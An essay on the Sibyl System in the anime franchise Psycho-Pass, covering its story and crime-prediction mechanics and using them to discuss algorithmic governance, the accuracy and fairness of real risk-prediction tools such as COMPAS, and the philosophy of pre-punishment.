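# The Sibyl System in Psycho-Pass and governance by predictive judgment

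## What is the Sibyl System, and how does it govern?

*Psycho-Pass* is a Japanese science-fiction franchise, mostly animated, about a police unit in twenty-second-century Japan, which is governed by the Sibyl System. Sibyl scans people's minds as they walk down the street and gives each person a number for how likely they are to commit a crime. It authorises the police to stun, detain or kill those whose number is too high, whether or not they have done anything. It also steers people into careers. Sibyl is a network of living human brains, taken from people its own scans cannot judge, but the public believes it is an impartial machine.

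Production I.G made the original series for the broadcaster Fuji TV, and Katsuyuki Motohiro and Naoyoshi Shiotani directed it. The lead writer, Gen Urobuchi, was already known for the series *Puella Magi Madoka Magica*. He wanted a dystopia in the manner of Philip K. Dick, the American author whose story "The Minority Report" (1956) is about police who arrest people for murders they have not yet committed. Shiotani has named the film of that story among his influences, along with *Blade Runner*, *Gattaca* and *Brazil*. The title is a pun, since "Psycho-Pass" and "psychopath" are written the same way in Japanese script.

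### The story and its people

Akane Tsunemori, the heroine, joins the police in the opening episode as an Inspector, an officer in good standing. She supervises Shinya Kogami, a former Inspector whom Sibyl has reclassified as a latent criminal, a person whose number marks them as likely to offend. Latent criminals who do police work are called Enforcers. The scans of Shogo Makishima, the murderer they hunt through the first season, come back clean whatever he does. Kirito Kamui, the antagonist of the second season, survived a plane crash. Surgeons rebuilt him from the bodies of many other people, and the scanners can no longer read him. Arata Shindo is one of two new Inspectors at the centre of the third season, by which time Akane has lost her post and been detained.

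The first season ran for 22 episodes, from October 2012 to March 2013. Makishima hands out helmets that copy the clean readings of bystanders, which let wearers rob and kill in view of the scanners. He uses the riots that follow as cover for a raid on the building that houses Sibyl. Akane learns what Sibyl is, keeps the secret, and tries to take Makishima alive, but Kogami deserts and kills him.

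The second season (11 episodes, October to December 2014) begins a little over a year later, according to the synopsis in Prime Video's *PSYCHO-PASS*. A bombing in the city centre leads the police to a ring of latent criminals who claim that their leader, Kamui, can lower a person's number. Kamui wants to force Sibyl to admit that it cannot judge a group, and therefore cannot judge itself. The season resolves this with the collective Psycho-Pass, a single reading of a group as if it were one person.

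*Psycho-Pass: The Movie* (January 2015) takes Akane to a Southeast Asian state in civil war, whose leaders have begun to use Sibyl on a limited scale. She finds Kogami there among the rebels. *Sinners of the System* (January to March 2019) is three films about other characters. In *Crime and Punishment*, a supposedly humane centre for latent criminals turns out to be working them to death on nuclear waste. In *First Guardian*, a military pilot named Teppei Sugo learns that the aid he thought he was dropping to his comrades was a chemical weapon. *On the Other Side of Love and Hate* follows Kogami to the Tibetan Plateau, where he is among private peacekeepers who have secretly been running the war they claim to be ending.

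The third season (eight episodes, October to December 2019) opens in Tokyo in 2120. Shindo and his partner, Kei Mikhail Ignatov, pursue Bifrost, a secret society whose members bet on political and social events and then rig them. The film *First Inspector* (March 2020) finishes that story. Sibyl orders Shindo to kill the antagonist, Koichi Azusawa, but lets him make an arrest instead when he refuses.

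Production I.G made the most recent film, *Psycho-Pass: Providence*, for the franchise's tenth anniversary (Loo, 2022, *Psycho-Pass Anime Launches 10th Anniversary With New Film*). It opened in Japan on 12 May 2023. The synopsis on TheTVDB, a television and film database, sets the story in January 2118, before the third season, and the film explains some of what that season left unexplained. Akane investigates an attack on a foreign ship by a group that wants a scientist's papers, and Kogami returns to work with her. The film also introduces the Conflict Coefficient, which extends Sibyl's reach by rating whole communities for the likelihood of conflict.

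*Providence* was still the latest instalment in July 2026, according to *Law and Algorithmic Futures in Psycho-Pass* (Siddiqui, 2026), a legal scholar's reading of the whole franchise. Later reports were about merchandise. *アニメ『PSYCHO-PASS』より「ドミネーター」のカプセルトイが2027年3月より発売* (としあど, 2026) announced a capsule toy of the Dominator, the police weapon of the series, for March 2027. These reports do not mention another season or film in preparation.

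### From the street scanner to the cell

Scanners and security drones all over the city automatically and continuously take what the series calls cymatic scans, biometric readings from which Sibyl infers a person's state of mind. Each scan updates a running record, the person's Psycho-Pass, which covers mood and personality as well as criminal tendency. Sibyl also uses this record to advise or decide on many other parts of life, from which work a person may do to whom they might marry.

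Two parts of the Psycho-Pass matter for policing: the Hue, a colour that shows how much stress a person is under, and the Crime Coefficient, a number meant to measure their supposed propensity to commit crime. People in the story watch their Hue anxiously, since a clear one is good and a "clouded" one is bad. Legal consequences, however, depend on the Crime Coefficient. Psycho-Pass Wiki's *Crime Coefficient*, a fan reference, says Sibyl calculates this number from the person's stress level and other biological readings.

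A scan measures a person's physical and mental state at that moment, including fear, anger and grief. The Sibyl System interprets that state as a tendency to commit crimes later, which it expresses as a Crime Coefficient. The number has legal force even without evidence of a plan, a weapon or a victim.

The state expects anyone whose reading worsens to go for therapy. Police officers are the clearest examples of what happens when someone puts it off, because their work exposes them to the experiences that cloud a mind. Kogami was an Inspector until one of his Enforcers died horribly in an unsolved murder case. He pursued the case when he should have been in treatment, his Crime Coefficient climbed, and Sibyl demoted him to Enforcer. Nobuchika Ginoza, the senior Inspector in Akane's unit, refuses intensive therapy late in the first season so he can keep hunting Makishima. His father dies in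 the hunt, and by the last episode Ginoza is an Enforcer too.

A person whose Crime Coefficient reaches 100 becomes a latent criminal. The status describes something Sibyl claims to have found in the person and requires no offence. Shusei Kagari, an Enforcer in Akane's unit, received it at the age of five. Yayoi Kunizuka was a guitarist before she was classified as a latent criminal. In the episode "Devil's Crossroad", she is in an institution, waiting for the day when she can play again. No court has sentenced her, so she has no fixed release date. She eventually gets out by agreeing to become an Enforcer.

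Confinement ends that way for a few people, but the story is vague about how it ends for most. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Psycho-Pass* entry, a score above the limit leads to therapy, imprisonment or both. The worst case in the franchise is the nuclear-waste centre in *Crime and Punishment*, where managers use drugs, therapy and labour to keep the inmates docile and their readings low. The centre therefore looks successful by Sibyl's own measure, even though radiation is killing the inmates and new ones replace the dead.

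The classification also changes how people behave. Siddiqui points out that Inspectors live in fear of a clouded Hue. Enforcers, whose Hues are already clouded, are often more relaxed. Having nothing left to lose can also push a person towards crime. Nobuo Okura, the fugitive in the first episode, reasons that the scan has already settled his whole future, so he may as well commit the crime.

### Inspectors, Enforcers and the Dominator

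The police who deal with these cases, sometimes by shooting people, belong to the Criminal Investigation Division of the Public Safety Bureau, which is part of a welfare ministry. This arrangement fits the way the system treats a high Crime Coefficient as something like a diagnosis. Its vocabulary is also clinical: people receive therapy, their criminality is "latent", and those who offend without raising their number are "asymptomatic".

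Each unit consists of a few Inspectors and the Enforcers they supervise. Inspectors have the authority and are responsible for the case, while Enforcers do much of the tracking and most of the dangerous work. Other officers call Enforcers hunting dogs. They live inside the Bureau and cannot go about freely, and their own Inspectors may shoot them if they become a threat. The series gives a practical, if grim, reason for this division of labour. Thinking like a murderer can raise a person's Crime Coefficient, so the work goes to people Sibyl has already classed as latent criminals. When Joji Saiga, a former professor of psychology, lectured investigators on criminal profiling, some of their Crime Coefficients rose. Police in good standing still regularly become Enforcers, as Kogami, Ginoza and Ginoza's father did.

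Both ranks carry the Dominator, a large handgun with a built-in scanner. The article *PSYCHO PASS* on Moegirlpedia, a Chinese fan encyclopedia, describes how it works. The weapon first checks who is holding it, since only Inspectors and Enforcers may use one. It speaks to the holder in a voice that nobody else can hear. When the officer points it at someone, it scans them, and Sibyl uses the reading to decide whether the trigger will move and what a shot will do.

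| Crime Coefficient | Status of the person | Effect of the Dominator |
|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | Not a target | The trigger stays locked |
| 100 to 299 | Latent criminal | Paralyzer mode: the shot stuns |
| 300 and over | Serious threat to society | Lethal Eliminator mode: the shot kills |

Psycho-Pass Wiki gives these bands, and Moegirlpedia agrees on the one for paralysis. Neither is precise about a reading of exactly 300, but the title of the second season's opening episode, "The Scales of Justice <299/300>", matches the table's boundary between nonlethal and lethal force. A third, rarer setting, the Decomposer, destroys its target completely.

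The first episode shows how these rules can endanger a crime victim. Okura has kidnapped and raped a woman, and Kogami kills him with the Dominator, as his reading allows. But the trauma has raised the woman's own Crime Coefficient past the lethal threshold, so Kogami turns the weapon on her. Akane stops him by shooting him with her own Dominator, which fires because he is a latent criminal. If he had still been an Inspector with a clean reading, the trigger would have locked and the woman would have died. Akane then talks to her until her reading falls, and Ginoza stuns the woman, leaving her unconscious but alive.

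An officer therefore keeps some discretion, but only to show restraint. She can decline to pull the trigger, wait, or calm the target until a lower setting applies. Siddiqui sees "a sliver of autonomy" in this, and Akane regularly uses it. She cannot act against someone whom Sibyl has cleared. In "Saint's Supper" she aims a Dominator at Makishima as he prepares to kill her friend Yuki, but the weapon will not fire because his reading is too low. He gives her a shotgun, but she cannot bring herself to kill him with it, and he murders Yuki in front of her.

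The weapon also needs a connection to Sibyl. In the episode "Rearing Conventions", the unit investigates deaths at a drone factory whose owners have cut it off from every outside network to keep hackers out. Inside, the officers get no readings and their Dominators don't work, so they have to move the fight to a place with a signal. Under Sibyl, a single authority makes policing decisions remotely, and the officers on the scene largely carry them out.

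Sibyl can also set its own rules aside. Citizens experience the Dominator's Crime Coefficient thresholds of 100 and 300 as fixed, and Sibyl nearly always follows them, but several scenes show that it can suspend them immediately when it has a reason. In "The Gate to Judgment", the head of the Bureau, Chief Joshu Kasei, overrides a Dominator to kill Kagari. Later in the season, Akane bargains with Sibyl for a weapon that stays in Paralyzer mode whatever the target's Crime Coefficient. She means to use it on Makishima and, if necessary, on Kogami. In *First Inspector*, Sibyl waives its rules to have Azusawa killed.

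### The brains in Nona Tower

Sibyl's hardware sits under Nona Tower, which belongs to the welfare ministry. Makishima uses riots to divert attention from a raid on the tower. His associate Choe Gu-sung reaches the basement with Kagari in pursuit, and both see the hardware before Chief Kasei arrives and kills them. The Bureau lets it appear that Kagari has run away, and his colleagues spend the following episodes looking for him.

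The Sibyl System is a large array of human brains, linked together and working as one computer. In the episode "Iron Heart", Kasei explains this to Makishima, who is by then a prisoner. The brains belonged to people who were criminally asymptomatic, meaning that their Crime Coefficients stayed low whatever they intended or did. The Japanese term, *menzai taishitsu*, means roughly a constitution exempt from guilt. Sibyl cannot score such people accurately, so it recruits them, arguing that minds so detached from ordinary feeling make up for the system's weaknesses. It offers Makishima a place, but he declines, saying he would rather be a player in the game than its umpire.

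Kasei looks like an elderly woman, but her body is artificial, and members of the network take turns inhabiting it. The member who talks to Makishima is Kozaburo Toma, whom the police never caught for the murders that destroyed Kogami's career. Makishima kills Toma and escapes, and another member takes over the body. By the second season its occupant is Misako Togane, the founder of a medical foundation and the mother of one of the Enforcers. Sibyl thus fills the post of police chief with its own members, although the public and nearly all of Kasei's staff believe she is a human advised by a machine.

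The figure usually given for the network's size is 247 brains, but neither Siddiqui nor SF Encyclopedia gives a count. The network's composition is better supported, since both sources agree on it and two episodes show it.

In "Where Justice Lies", Sibyl tells Akane directly what it is. It chose her because she understands that the system is necessary even though she does not think it is justified, and it wants her to bring Makishima back alive. She agrees on condition that it withdraws its order to kill Kogami. The attempt fails because Kogami reaches Makishima first, but Sibyl lets her live and keep her post as long as she says nothing. She continues as an Inspector, now knowing whose orders come through the gun. In the final episode, she tells Sibyl that someone will one day shut it down.

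The public knows none of this, but it does know that life is orderly. In Siddiqui's account, Sibyl grew out of a domestic demand for stability and efficiency while the rest of the world fell into war. Most citizens have work, entertainment and things to buy, so Daniel Hourigan, a scholar of law and culture whom Siddiqui follows on this point, doubts that "dystopia" quite describes the country. Still, some of the calm depends on ignorance, because the country is closed off from its neighbours and Sibyl has edited the history that people can read online.

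Sibyl is hard to classify. Everyone who lives under it sees a machine that converts readings into numbers and then into orders. But its components are human beings with memories, one of whom, Toma, is a murderer, and when it talks to Akane it weighs her arguments and sometimes gives way. Siddiqui places it between a human and a robotic intelligence but thinks it still serves as a picture of automated rule because it has the same effects on people. That reading is fair as long as it acknowledges that Sibyl is a committee posing as a machine, and so can have motives and change its mind in ways a machine cannot.

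### Algocracy, legitimacy and opacity

Algocracy is rule in which algorithms make public decisions or tightly constrain them. For example, a speed camera measures a car's speed, a program reads the number plate, and the owner receives a fine without any officer making a decision. Algorithms that constrain officials are more common and harder to notice. A benefits clerk may enter a family's circumstances into a form and be allowed to pass on only the sum the software returns, so the software effectively makes the decision. An Inspector with a Dominator is much closer to the clerk than to the camera. Whether Sibyl is an algocracy in the strict sense depends on how much weight one gives to the brains, but it plainly operates like one outwardly, comparing a number with a threshold to determine a consequence.

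Legitimacy is the right to rule, as distinct from ruling well or being accepted. Suppose the traffic lights fail at a busy junction and a passer-by starts directing traffic. Even if she does it better than the police would and drivers are glad to obey her, she has no right to fine one who ignores her. Similarly, Sibyl's streets are safe and its citizens mostly content, but neither fact alone settles whether it has the right to lock up Yayoi Kunizuka. Sibyl draws this distinction itself when it remarks that Akane accepts its necessity but doubts its justification.

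A decision is opaque when the people it affects cannot learn or understand how it was reached. A bank that refuses a loan, for example, may cite a credit score without giving a reason the applicant could check or dispute, either because the bank keeps the formula secret or because the formula is too complicated for anyone to explain. Citizens under Sibyl can find out their Hue and face the consequences of their Crime Coefficient, but nobody shows them how the scan produces the number, and the state kills to conceal what does the calculation. Outside fiction, Siddiqui finds a milder version in predictive policing, the use of data to forecast where crime will happen or who will commit it. Police forces often adopt these tools in secret, and mostly without the consent of the people they use them on.

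## Can a person's future crimes be predicted as the Crime Coefficient claims?

In the first episode, the Crime Coefficient of Chika Shimazu, a hostage who has done nothing wrong, rises in one night from 110 to 162.9 and then to over 300 when Kogami aims at her and almost kills her, according to Psycho-Pass Wiki. It falls back out of the lethal range once Akane convinces her that she will live. Shimazu's past and plans stay the same throughout, and only what other people are doing to her changes.

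The Crime Coefficient of Shimazu's kidnapper, Okura, also climbs, from 126.3 to 193.6 when Kagari takes aim and to over 300 when Kogami kills him. He tells Shimazu that he followed the rules all his life until one scanner flagged him. "They already treat me like I'm a criminal," he complains, and he no longer expects to find a job or marry. His becoming a kidnapper fits the forecast, but he gives the forecast as his reason, so his case alone can't settle whether the scanner found a dangerous man or helped to make one. Earlier that night, Akane tries out her Dominator on Tomomi Masaoka, a veteran Enforcer. He reads over 120, about the same as Okura at the start, though he is a calm detective who seems quite normal to her.

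### A state, a disposition or an act

The Crime Coefficient could describe a person's present state, a lasting disposition or a future act. A cyclist who screams at the driver who has just knocked her down is in an angry state, which will probably pass by evening. If she loses her temper in most arguments for years, she has an angry disposition. Hitting somebody next March would be a future act, and whether she does it depends partly on her temper and partly on whom she meets, what they say to her and whether a friend is there to pull her away.

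Claims about a person's current state, disposition and future acts need different tests. A researcher can check a reading of someone's state against other signs of how they feel at the time. Checking a disposition takes readings on many days, good and bad. The only way to check a forecast of an act is to leave the person free and see what they do.

The series' publicity switches between the three. Netflix says the scans show "how likely they are to commit a crime", which is a forecast of acts. Apple TV refers to "criminal potential", which sounds like a disposition, but also tells viewers that "thinking about a crime makes you guilty", which is about a state.

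In the show, the scanners mostly detect a person's temporary mental state. Shimazu's reading rises and falls with her terror, and the review blog Random Curiosity notes Ginoza's remark that a high score may be a temporary effect of the wrong medication. Akira Kitazawa, the bomber at the start of the second season, comes closer to having a criminal disposition. According to Psycho-Pass Wiki, his career stalled once it became clear that his Crime Coefficient tends to rise under pressure. That tendency seems to be lasting. But the Dominator responds only to his current score, so when Akane corners him just over the lethal threshold, she is able to calm him down and stun him.

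Sibyl measures a person's current mental state but presents the result as a forecast of what they will do. It then assigns them a status that may last for life, which would make sense only if it had measured a lasting disposition. Even an accurate reading of a temporary state wouldn't justify that status, just as burnt toast setting off a working smoke alarm wouldn't justify condemning the house.

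### A murder that the scanners miss

Makishima's helmets produce the opposite error. In "Sweet Poison", the fourteenth episode, a man in a helmet robs a pharmacy and kills the staff, and no alarm sounds because his reading is too low. He then beats a woman named Hiroko Fuji to death with a hammer in the street in front of a crowd, police drones and a scanner, according to Psycho-Pass Wiki's *Sweet Poison*. The onlookers stare, and some film it, as the review blog Lost in Anime notes. One commenter on Angry Anime Bitches' *Psycho-Pass Episode 14* (2013) interpreted the drones as questioning Fuji, because her stress was rising as she died. That interpretation would fit what happened to Shimazu.

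The killer's helmet copies the Crime Coefficient of whoever is nearby, so his safety depends on who that is. Near Akane it picks up 32, which would keep a Dominator locked, but near Kogami it picks up 282.6, which would unlock the weapon.

People can fool most instruments, but the helmets are so deadly because the city has stopped relying on any other evidence. Fuji is killed with a hammer on a street full of witnesses, yet the killer's low reading outweighs everything they see. A forecast is useful when nobody yet knows what will happen, but here everyone present can see the crime. Akane concludes that the police "lack any means to combat crimes like this". Kogami finds the killer, Junmei Ito, by an older method. He assumes the killer had a motive and looks for someone with a grudge against Fuji. Psycho-Pass Wiki's *The Town Where Sulfur Falls* describes how, in the following episode, footage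 of the killings circulates online, more criminals get helmets, and frightened citizens take bloody revenge in the name of self-defence.

### Why an excellent test can be wrong about most people it flags

Even if nobody forges a reading and the Crime Coefficient does forecast acts, it could still be wrong about most of the people it condemns, for an arithmetical reason. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country has 100 million people, of whom 100,000 will commit a serious crime in the coming year. The state has a test that flags 99% of the future offenders and clears 99% of everybody else.

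| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will offend | 99,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Will not offend | 999,000 | 98,901,000 | 99,900,000 |
| Total | 1,098,000 | 98,902,000 | 100,000,000 |

The test catches nearly every offender. It also flags almost a million harmless people, because 1% of a huge group is a lot of people. Only 99,000 of the 1,098,000 people it flags, about 9%, are true cases. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer:

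(0.99 × 0.001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.09

The 0.001 in the formula is the base rate, the share of the population who will offend. A low base rate also makes "accuracy" misleading, because this test is right for 99% of the population, but a test that flagged nobody would be right for 99.9%.

A defender of Sibyl could answer this problem in at least two ways. The first is to clear harmless people more reliably. If the test cleared 99.9% of them, about half of the people it flagged would be true cases. The second is to scan people twice and flag only those who fail both scans. If the two scans' mistakes were independent, this alone would raise the share of true cases to about 91%. Sibyl already scans people constantly, but its mistakes are probably not independent. A woman whose terror pushes her over the limit on one scan will still be terrified a minute later, and someone in mourning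 may fail scans for months.

The remaining way to reduce false alarms is to test only people who are already more likely to offend. If one person in ten in the tested group will offend, the same 99% test is right about 92% of the people it flags. Real tools get some of this advantage because courts, prisons and probation services mostly use them on people who have been arrested or convicted. Sibyl doesn't get it because it scans everyone.

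### What real forecasts have achieved

No real tool comes close to 99%. COMPAS, one of the most widely used in the United States, is typical. Defendants answer 137 questions after arrest, including whether their parents ever went to jail and how many of their friends take illegal drugs, and the program returns a score from 1 to 10, according to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*. A defendant who guesses which answers count against him can lower his score by lying, as Ito lowers his with a helmet. In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid showed that people without any training in criminal justice could predict reoffending about as well as COMPAS. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* repeated their comparison with the same data, and participants learned after each answer whether they were right. They were right 64% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS and 68% for a simple statistical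 model that the researchers built. Without feedback, participants were right 62% of the time.

Newer work reports a similar figure. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) puts the best model for predicting re-arrest within a year or two at just under 70%, and calls this a weak result given how common re-arrest is. The 1,325 members of the public surveyed for *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring* overestimated how accurate such tools are.

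Violence is much rarer than re-arrest, so the base rate matters more. Researchers often judge a tool by its AUC, the chance that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who reoffends than to one who does not. A coin toss gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.68 for violent reoffending across 19 instruments. At that level, if 3% of a group will be violent, a tool that is right about most of the people it flags will flag so few that it misses most of the violent ones.

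The Chicago police ran into this problem with their Strategic Subjects List. In March 2013 they listed 426 people whom they believed to be at very high risk of gun violence. The first version of the model used only shared arrests. A person's score went up if the police had once arrested them alongside someone who later died by homicide, and more distant links through a shared acquaintance also counted. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016), an evaluation of the pilot for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, examined the city's homicide trend and compared the listed people with others who had similar records and scores but were not on the list.

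Three of the 405 people murdered in Chicago over the following year were on the list. Its members were 233 times more likely than the average resident to die this way, but 99.3% of them did not. Being on the list made no detectable difference to a person's chance of being shot or killed, but it did affect arrests. Listed people were 2.88 times more likely than the comparison group to be arrested for a shooting, although this is based on nine arrests against five. The police told the evaluators that after a shooting, officers looked through the list for suspects, even though the model predicted victims.

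Saunders and her colleagues did not directly test the model's accuracy, and they studied only its first version. The Chicago Police Department (2016) replied that it was by then using a fifth version, which was more than three times as accurate. The model's developers also reported that, within 18 months, 29% of the top 400 people on a later list were involved in gun violence, which can include being a victim. That is an improvement, but about seven in ten of those people were not involved.

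Richer data than Chicago used might not have helped much, judging by the Fragile Families Challenge, which tested predictions of ordinary life events instead of crimes. The study behind it followed about 5,000 children born in large American cities between 1998 and 2000 and interviewed their parents from the birth until the child was 15, according to *Psychological Predictors of Sexual Intimate Partner Violence against Black and Hispanic Women*, which draws on the same data. Matthew Salganik and colleagues, who published the results of the Challenge in 2020, gave 160 teams thousands of facts about each family up to when the child was nine and asked them to predict six outcomes at 15, such as school grades and eviction. Even the best predictions were not very accurate, and only slightly better than those of a simple model that used four facts about each family.

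The closest real counterpart to Sibyl's ambitions is a British project. In April 2025 The Guardian reported that the government was creating a tool to identify the people most likely to kill. Statewatch's *UK Ministry of Justice secretly developing murder prediction system* drew on documents that the campaign group had obtained through freedom of information requests. They showed that Greater Manchester Police had shared data on between 100,000 and 500,000 people, and its files covered victims and witnesses as well as suspects. Later that year the ministry published its results in Setchi, Madgwick and colleagues (2025), *Risk of Serious Violence of those already known to the Probation Service*. All 274,811 people in the study had at least one conviction. The two accounts are compatible because a police force can share far more data than researchers use, and the police data covered only about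 8% of the people in the study.

Setchi and colleagues used over 1,500 variables, covering what officials knew about each person at the start of 2015, to predict convictions for serious violence over the next nine years. In that time, 4.5% of the men and 1.9% of the women were convicted. Of the men their best model flagged, about one in five were convicted, roughly four times the rate for all the men in the study. The report gives one in fifteen for women, but that figure is unstable. Among flagged women, 8.9% were convicted in the data used to build the model, and 4.5% in data not used to build it.

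The model for men was 93.5% accurate on new data, but a model that cleared every man would have been about 95.5% accurate, because the base rate was 4.5%. More elaborate methods hardly helped. The most complex of the three models scored 0.140 on the researchers' main measure, and the simplest scored 0.137. Adding local police data brought no improvement. The most precise warning signs for men were recorded incidents of violence in prison, especially against staff. The researchers write that nobody can predict an individual offence of this kind "with any high certainty", and that a tool can only show higher or lower risk.

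The ministry calls this a research project with no immediate effect on how it treats anyone, but Statewatch points out that the documents mention "future operationalisation". According to Statewatch's *UK over 1,300 people profiled daily by Ministry of Justice AI system*, prison and probation staff in England and Wales already use an older system, OASys, to assess more than 1,300 people a day, and these assessments include statistical predictions of reoffending.

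### Who bears the mistakes

A single accuracy figure doesn't show who is harmed by the errors, which was the issue in the COMPAS dispute. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined the scores of over 10,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. As *Algorithmic fairness* recounts, Black defendants who did not reoffend within two years were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be scored as higher risk. White defendants who did reoffend were almost twice as likely as Black ones to have a low score. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, defended it on a different measure, since a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race.

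Both sides could be right. Suppose a tool assesses two groups of 1,000 defendants, and police later re-arrest 500 people in the first group and 200 in the second. The tool flags 500 people in the first group and 200 in the second, and 60% of those flagged in each group are re-arrested. By Northpointe's standard, it treats the groups alike. But it wrongly flags 200 of the 500 people in the first group who are not re-arrested (40%), and 80 of the 800 in the second (10%). When the groups' re-arrest rates differ, an imperfect tool cannot equalise both measures.

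That argument relies on re-arrest being a fair record of who offended, which it often isn't, because many crimes never come to police attention and some neighbourhoods get far more police attention than others. The two sides of the COMPAS dispute also used slightly different definitions of reoffending. According to *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026), Northpointe built its scale to predict a new offence within two years, while ProPublica counted new arrests in that period, citing Northpointe's own guide for practitioners. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of the research, accepts that risk tools have predictive power but recommends more trust in studies whose outcomes depend less on policing, such as whether a defendant turned up in court.

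*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* includes a worked example of how policing distorts a risk score. The same tool rates two groups on ten yes-or-no risk factors, and 3% of each group will be violent. More than half of the people it flags in the less policed group will be violent, compared with only 11% in the more policed group. The violent people have the same risk profile in both groups, but the harmless people in the more policed group have more risk factors on file, so the tool flags more of them.

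### Why a detained person cannot prove the forecast wrong

Sibyl makes these errors much harder to find because it acts on its forecasts. A murder by someone it cleared exposes the mistake, but when it locks up someone who would have lived peacefully, the absence of a crime looks like successful prevention. In the invented country above, the state would hold 999,000 harmless people, and none of them could ever prove the mistake. Officials see only the errors in which they failed to stop someone, so experience keeps pushing them to lower the threshold.

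Such a system also produces records that seem to confirm its predictions. Sibyl classified Kagari as a latent criminal when he was five, so nobody can find out what he would have been like at twenty without that label. Okura did offend, which makes his scan look accurate even if the scan influenced his decision. Chicago shows a milder form of this feedback loop. If officers consult a list of risky people whenever there is a shooting, they will arrest more people from the list, and anyone who judges the list by arrests will think it was accurate. The claim that 29% of the top 400 were involved in gun violence therefore needs care if arrests were part of the count.

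Researchers who study real tools face a weaker version of the same difficulty. Setchi and colleagues excluded anyone who spent 90% or more of the nine years in custody, to reduce bias. They also note that probation staff already supervise and support the riskiest people more closely. Some people the model seemed to flag wrongly may have stayed out of trouble because of that help, so the model may be more accurate than it looks. The cleanest test would be to leave a random sample of flagged people free and untreated and count how many offend. Few governments would do this with people they believe to be dangerous, and Sibyl has no reason to try it.

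### The best case for Sibyl's forecasts

Police officers, psychiatrists and judges who rely on experience often predict worse than a statistical forecast. Setchi and colleagues cite research from over 30 countries which suggests that structured tools built on data predict violent reoffending better than clinical judgement alone. The lay people who matched COMPAS do not overturn this, since they answered one narrow question from the same data and got feedback after every case, which professionals rarely get at work. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), a study of a tool called RisCanvi in Catalonia's prisons, cites evidence that assessments are most accurate when trained staff follow a structured method and can overrule the model. Akane does something like this when she sees that Shimazu's reading is wrong, although the Dominator lets her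 overrule Sibyl only by not firing. Overruling the model does not always work in Catalonia either, since prosecutors have opposed release by quoting the original scores after staff had lowered them and given reasons.

Sibyl also has data that no real tool can match. In the British study, facts that change over time, such as a person's drinking or relationships, came from the latest assessment on file before 2015, which could be years out of date. Some of these facts, such as housing problems, predicted serious violence less well than the researchers expected, especially for men, and Setchi and colleagues suggest that outdated records may be why. They recommend fresher data and automatic alerts when something important changes. Sibyl has both for everyone because it scans people's minds, and it doesn't depend on what they admit in a questionnaire. In *Psycho-Pass Writer, AI Researcher Discuss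 Fact vs. Fiction of Sibyl System*, Morrissy reports on an online programme in which the artificial intelligence researcher Kō Ishiyama discussed the system with Makoto Fukami, one of the series' scriptwriters. Ishiyama said it is already possible to estimate a person's likelihood of committing crime from large amounts of data, and that scientists might one day build something as capable as Sibyl if they could reverse engineer the brain.

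How much accuracy Sibyl needs also depends on what follows from a flag. Saunders and colleagues make this point about Chicago: if a flag leads to cheap and harmless help, false alarms matter little, and they become a huge problem once the response is invasive. A scanner that sent stressed people to a counsellor could be wrong nine times out of ten and still do some good. (Whether even a correct forecast could justify detention is a separate question, and the next section takes it up.)

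Better data cannot remove all the uncertainty, because some of it comes from outside the person's mind. As Setchi and colleagues explain, serious violence depends on how people react to situations that "they may or may not encounter". A perfect scan of the cyclist would not reveal whether a driver will knock her down next March. The Crime Coefficient is therefore most credible as a prediction of the next few minutes, when the situation is already in view and the person's state matters most. Sibyl might well beat any officer's guess about who is about to lash out. Its predictions are less credible over longer periods, but it uses the same kind of reading to classify a five-year-old.

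## If the prediction were right, would it be fair to act before the crime?

Shusei Kagari was five when a scan marked him as a latent criminal. Nothing in the series suggests that he had hurt anyone by then or wanted to. When Akane meets him, he is a young Enforcer who jokes constantly, hates the system and has little patience with the criminals he hunts. Aparisi-França (2020) writes in *No Rest for the Wicked*, an essay on justice in the series, that latent criminals are usually confined for life and that some people are born with worse readings than average.

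Suppose the scan was right and Kagari, left alone, would have grown up to kill somebody. The worry about false alarms then disappears. A defender of Sibyl could also argue that Kagari's victim would have been as real as he is, and that officials who foresaw the murder and did nothing would share the blame. Since 1992, philosophers have debated whether any objection remains, using the example of a much smaller crime.

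### A speeding ticket for tomorrow

Futility Closet's *Speeding Indeed* (2025) retells the story of Algy, a motorist who plans to break the speed limit on a remote road at 10:31 tomorrow morning. He radios Ben, a police officer, and says he will pay the fine if Ben writes the ticket today but will flee the country if Ben waits. Ben writes the ticket and cashes Algy's cheque, and the next morning Algy speeds as promised. Christopher New, the philosopher who invented the case, thought that Ben might have done nothing wrong. In his view, "only epistemic, rather than moral, constraints" may stop us from punishing people in advance, meaning that the obstacle is our limited knowledge of the future.

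New's argument is aimed at retributivists, who think punishment is right because wrongdoers deserve it. On one version of this view, a crime upsets a moral balance and punishment restores it, so it seems not to matter which comes first, much as a diner can pay before or after the meal. Some rewards already come before the act, and New's example was a government that honours kamikaze pilots before they fly. The legal philosopher John Danaher, on his blog, doubts that the comparison with rewards settles much, because we usually demand more justification for harming people than for rewarding them (Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Ethics of Pre-Punishment (Part Two)* (2012)).

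Saul Smilansky replied to New in 1994 that punishing Algy today fails to respect him as a person who can make his own choices. Until 10:31 tomorrow, Algy can still decide to drive slowly. Smilansky calls this a "window of moral opportunity", and Ben treats it as already closed. Even if Ben can know what Algy will do, Smilansky argued, Algy is innocent and still has the power to stay so.

New answered that respect can also mean taking Algy at his word. If Algy has announced a firm plan, waiting to see whether he goes through with it treats him as weak-willed. And if Ben knows that Algy will speed, giving him a chance to refrain is "no more than an empty gesture". Kaiserman, in *What's Wrong with Prepunishment?*, sides with New and compares Algy to a convicted speeder who owns a time machine that he will never use. The speeder *could* go back and prevent his own offence, but nobody would think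 this makes his punishment unfair. Kaiserman asks why an unused power to avoid a future offence should matter more than an unused power to undo a past one.

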